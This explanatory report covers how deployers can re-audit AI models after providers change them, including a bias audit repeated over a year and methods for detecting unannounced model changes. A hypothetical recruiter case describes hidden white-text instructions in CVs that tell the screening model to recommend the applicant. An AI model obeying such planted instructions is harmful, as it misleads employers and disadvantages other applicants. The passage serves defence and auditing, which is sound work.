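| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Voluntary | New attacks or a changed view of the threats | The company updates its safeguards and safety case | None fixed | Whether an update is necessary |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Voluntary | The calendar | Anthropic publishes a new Risk Report | Every three to six months | How much to re-test after a jailbreak |

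## Re-testing by organisations that use a model they do not control

Most of these rules apply to the company that builds the model. A deployer, such as a recruiter, bank or hospital that builds someone else's model into its own work, can't inspect a patch, may never hear about it, and usually can't query the old version for comparison. The provider can change the classifiers, the settings or even the weights without changing the model's name, so the deployer's audit may no longer describe the system it is using.

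A provider's changes to a model matter legally as well as technically. New York City has required independent bias audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023, and an employer can rely on the result for up to a year. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that compliance documents may refer to a model the provider no longer serves.

### A bias audit repeated after a year

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how well such an audit holds up. Language models were given a startup pitch and asked whether to invest and how many euros to put in. Only the founder's name and university varied, to signal gender, one of six origins, and an elite or less prestigious education. Each run sent each of 216 combinations 25 times, for 5,400 requests, and the whole study used 248,400 requests.

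The task was venture investment, not hiring, and Facchini doesn't claim that favouring elite graduates is unfair. The preference was simply large enough to measure repeatedly. The table shows how much more the models offered elite founders, in standard deviations of the amounts:

| Provider | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.47 | GPT-4.1: 0.37; GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.34 | GPT-4.1: 0.38; GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.17 |
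| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 0.42 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 0.41 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 0.61 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1: 0.24 | V4 Pro: 0.77 | V4 Pro: 0.84 |
| Mistral | Large 2411: 0.23 | Large 2512: 0.51 | Large 2512: 0.57 |
| Anthropic | None | Claude Fable 5.1: 0.71 | Claude Fable 5.1: 0.88 |

All 16 runs favoured elite founders, but by very different amounts. In October, Facchini also tried pitches from five other industries, and the preference held in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

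GPT-4.1 was the only original model that Facchini could still test under its old name a year later. A joint test of nine effects showed that their overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). For example, an advantage of 0.30 for French names over white American ones had disappeared. But no single effect changed significantly under a stricter analysis, which treated the 36 founder names as the sample and corrected for testing nine effects. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that the model's behaviour changed than of which effects changed.

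The results for DeepSeek's models show how a narrow audit could mislead. Among the founders it funded, V3.1 gave elite graduates €30,435 more than the others, while V4 Pro gave them only €9,403 more. But the gap between the two groups' funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who tracked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. The two tests were a year apart, so the new model may not explain the whole difference.

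#### Separating the model from the measurement

A result can also change because the test changed. Facchini saved every prompt in 2025 and used a byte-for-byte identical file a year later. He applied the same rule to interpret all the answers, including 251 that broke the required format. Repeating the GPT-4.1 test after five weeks gave a rough measure of ordinary variation. The elite advantage changed by about 0.01 in that time, compared with 0.10 over the year.

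This rules out a changed prompt but doesn't identify the cause. Facchini's 2025 records don't show which model answered, so OpenAI could have changed how it served GPT-4.1 or served a different model under that name. Facchini also reports unchanged test code and settings only for the five weeks, so a difference in the test software over the year is harder to rule out.

Claude Fable 5.1 moved from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same name. With only one repeat per model, Facchini can't say whether that was a real change or noise. Facchini also settled on the theory after seeing the first two rounds of results, so those rounds are a weaker test of it than a new experiment would be.

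#### Four routines for deployers

Facchini recommends that deployers:

1. use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and record which model answered each request
2. treat a retirement notice, a redirect to another model or a changed technical fingerprint as a reason for a new audit
3. audit the decision itself as well as any amount attached to it
4. keep the prompts, their versions and the scoring rules, so that they can distinguish a change in the test from a change in the model

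Deployers can't rely on long notice. Facchini reviewed the policies and contracts of six companies and found that promised notice periods ranged from zero to six months and that no contract guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice before retiring a model in the study but gave three. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case.

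### Does every patch end an audit?

Facchini argues that audit evidence expires whenever the provider changes the model, and counts a new safety filter as a change. One example is the return of Fable 5 in July, which Facchini, after reviewing Anthropic's documents, describes as a new filter on unchanged weights.

Suppose an investment fund had audited Fable 5 in June using Facchini's method. If the new cyber classifier lets every pitch through, the same weights still produce the answers, so the June results remain good evidence. If it blocks a pitch, the answer may come from Opus 4.8, which the fund never audited. Startups that sell security software would probably be affected most.

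The fund can check this in an afternoon. If it sends 3,000 varied pitches, including many from security startups, and the classifier blocks none, the true block rate is probably below about 0.1%.

Facchini's rule is therefore too strict for a small classifier patch. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can alter the output of an unchanged model, and few deployers could repeat a whole audit each time. It makes more sense to treat the audit as provisional after any change until a short test shows whether the deployer's own results have changed. The rule works much better when the provider replaces the model, since all four successors in the study differed from their predecessors.

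### Noticing a change nobody announced

#### Version identifiers

The easiest check is to record the model identifier returned with every response. Some names are aliases that the provider moves to newer versions, which Anthropic typically did within a week of a release, according to its 2025 *Models overview*. A fixed identifier is better, but it won't reveal every change. Anthropic tells developers that the weights behind an identifier stay the same, while the safety classifiers, request routing and sampling logic can change.

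Deployers should also read the provider's changelog. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a change it disclosed in its changelog but not in the model's responses. Deployers can still miss a change that the provider hides. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic covertly limited the model's use for AI research, then reversed the policy after developers objected.

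#### Fixed prompts on a schedule

A deployer can send the same prompts every week and count how many outcomes change. *RADE* (2026) recommends this measure, along with a fresh set of requests to catch problems that the fixed set misses. The deployer also needs to know how many outcomes change by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same model version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

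Some published examples of silent model changes are open to doubt. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% over three months in 2023, and says this happened "without any version change". But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original study compared versions with different labels. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), an effect that was strong in a dated GPT-4o version in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers conclude that OpenAI silently updated the model. That is possible, but a fault in the test could also produce eight exact zeros.

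#### Comparing samples of output

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a more systematic comparison. The tester collects one batch of about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the current service, and a second batch of the same size from a reference. For a closed model, the second batch has to come from answers the deployer saved earlier. The test then counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If answers within each batch resemble one another more than they resemble the other batch, the model has probably changed. Shuffling answers between the batches shows how large a difference chance would produce.

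The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as compressed weights, with a 5% false alarm rate. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. The test could also detect fine-tuning on code using prompts from Wikipedia, so a deployer doesn't always have to guess which subject a provider retrained the model on.

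Running the test every hour costs much more, but later methods need far less text. Log-probability tracking sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the model gives to possible first tokens of its answer. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for prompts on which two first tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that one token dominates.

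In the table, the detection score is the chance that a changed model triggers a stronger signal than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Detection score | Cost per year | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra exam questions | 0.88 | $332 | Any service |
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 | Any service |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 | The 23% of services tested that return probabilities |
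| Near-tied prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 | The 78% of services tested where researchers found such prompts |

The last row comes from a larger set of models, so its score isn't exactly comparable with the others. Many of the changes were deliberately tiny, some only a single training step, which helps explain why model equality testing did worse here than in its own study.

Log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 services over more than four months, with none on the 19 services from OpenAI. Near-tied prompts flagged eight lasting changes across 53 services in 23 days. One of the eight matched a provider's changelog, and most of the others remain unconfirmed.

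Neither method identifies what changed, and new hardware can trigger either one. An alarm is therefore a reason for the deployer to run its own tests. The absence of an alarm is less informative, because a new safety classifier does not change the weights and should not block the letter "x". The two cheapest methods would probably miss a patch like the one on Fable 5. Model equality testing would also miss it unless the prompts included something the classifier blocks. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on resold access to models, warns that a pass applies only to the samples tested.

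### A recruiter learns of a patch

In a hypothetical case, a firm uses a pinned version of a model to sort job applications into interview, rejection or human review. The model's weights stay the same, but the provider announces that it has retrained a classifier to catch instructions hidden in documents, such as white text telling the model to recommend the applicant.

The firm has 1,000 test applications and saved the outcome for each one before the patch. When it ran them twice on the old configuration, 30 outcomes differed.

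#### The same day

The firm first checks what its software does when the classifier blocks a job application. If the software treats an error as a rejection, it is already turning down applicants because of the patch.

It then reruns the 1,000 applications and finds that 58 outcomes differ, well above the usual 30. Staff read all 58 and find that the classifier blocked 26, mostly CVs made with a template that stores invisible labels for screen readers. The other 32 are about what the firm would expect by chance, so it has no sign yet that the patch affected ordinary applications.

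The firm sends blocked applications to human reviewers and reconsiders anyone rejected since the patch. It also reruns its own collection of hidden instructions, because the provider's fix may not work with the way the firm converts documents to text.

#### Within a month

The firm repeats the part of its audit that compares groups of applicants, using matched applications that differ only in details such as the name. It compares block rates as well as interview rates, because blocked applicants may wait longer for an answer. It also tests more file formats and languages, tries new hidden instructions, and asks recruiters to check the model's recommendations on recent applications.

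Saving the outcome for each application lets the firm detect smaller changes. Suppose the test set has 500 applications from each of two groups, and the model invites about 40% to interview. With only the averages, the firm would need the gap between the groups to change by about 12 percentage points to have an 80% chance of noticing. By comparing each application with its earlier result, it has the same chance of noticing a change of roughly four points.

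#### The whole audit

The classifier patch alone doesn't justify repeating everything. The firm repeats its whole audit if:

- the provider replaces the model or retrains its weights
- the gap between groups changes by more than a limit the firm set in advance
- results shift and nobody can explain why
- the firm uses the model for a new purpose, such as rejecting people without human review
- the last audit reaches its expiry date

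These triggers differ from the provider's own criteria for a full audit because the firm needs to know only whether its hiring decisions are still sound. A change of weights is a stricter trigger for the firm than for the provider, because the provider can examine both versions. If the retraining was minor and the provider shares good evidence of its effects, the firm could reasonably start with the group comparison and expand the audit only if the results have changed.

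### When to stay on a fixed version

Staying on a fixed model version gives the firm time to test a replacement before relying on it, but that version may have a known flaw. With Anthropic's fixed identifiers, customers can receive a new classifier without changing versions, but a repair to the weights requires a new identifier. A firm that stays on the old identifier keeps more of the audit valid, but the flaw remains in the weights.

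Whether the firm can safely stay on the old model depends on who could exploit the flaw. A jailbreak that produces malware matters little to the recruiter if applicants never see the model's answers. If the flaw lets applicants write their own recommendation, the firm should move to the repaired version quickly or remove hidden text from documents before the old model reads them. If it can do neither, it should return the decisions to people.

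When a replacement is available, the firm can run both versions on the same applications while using only the old version's recommendations. This lets it compare them directly, which an unannounced patch would have made impossible. The firm should schedule the switch well before the old version retires and be able to finish an audit within weeks. According to Facchini, the hosting company Together AI promises only two to three weeks' notice before removing a model from its shared service, and three days' notice before redirecting requests to another model.

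A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers controls every update, but it also has to install every repair. A firm that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company doesn't have the same control. Log-probability tracking found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models.
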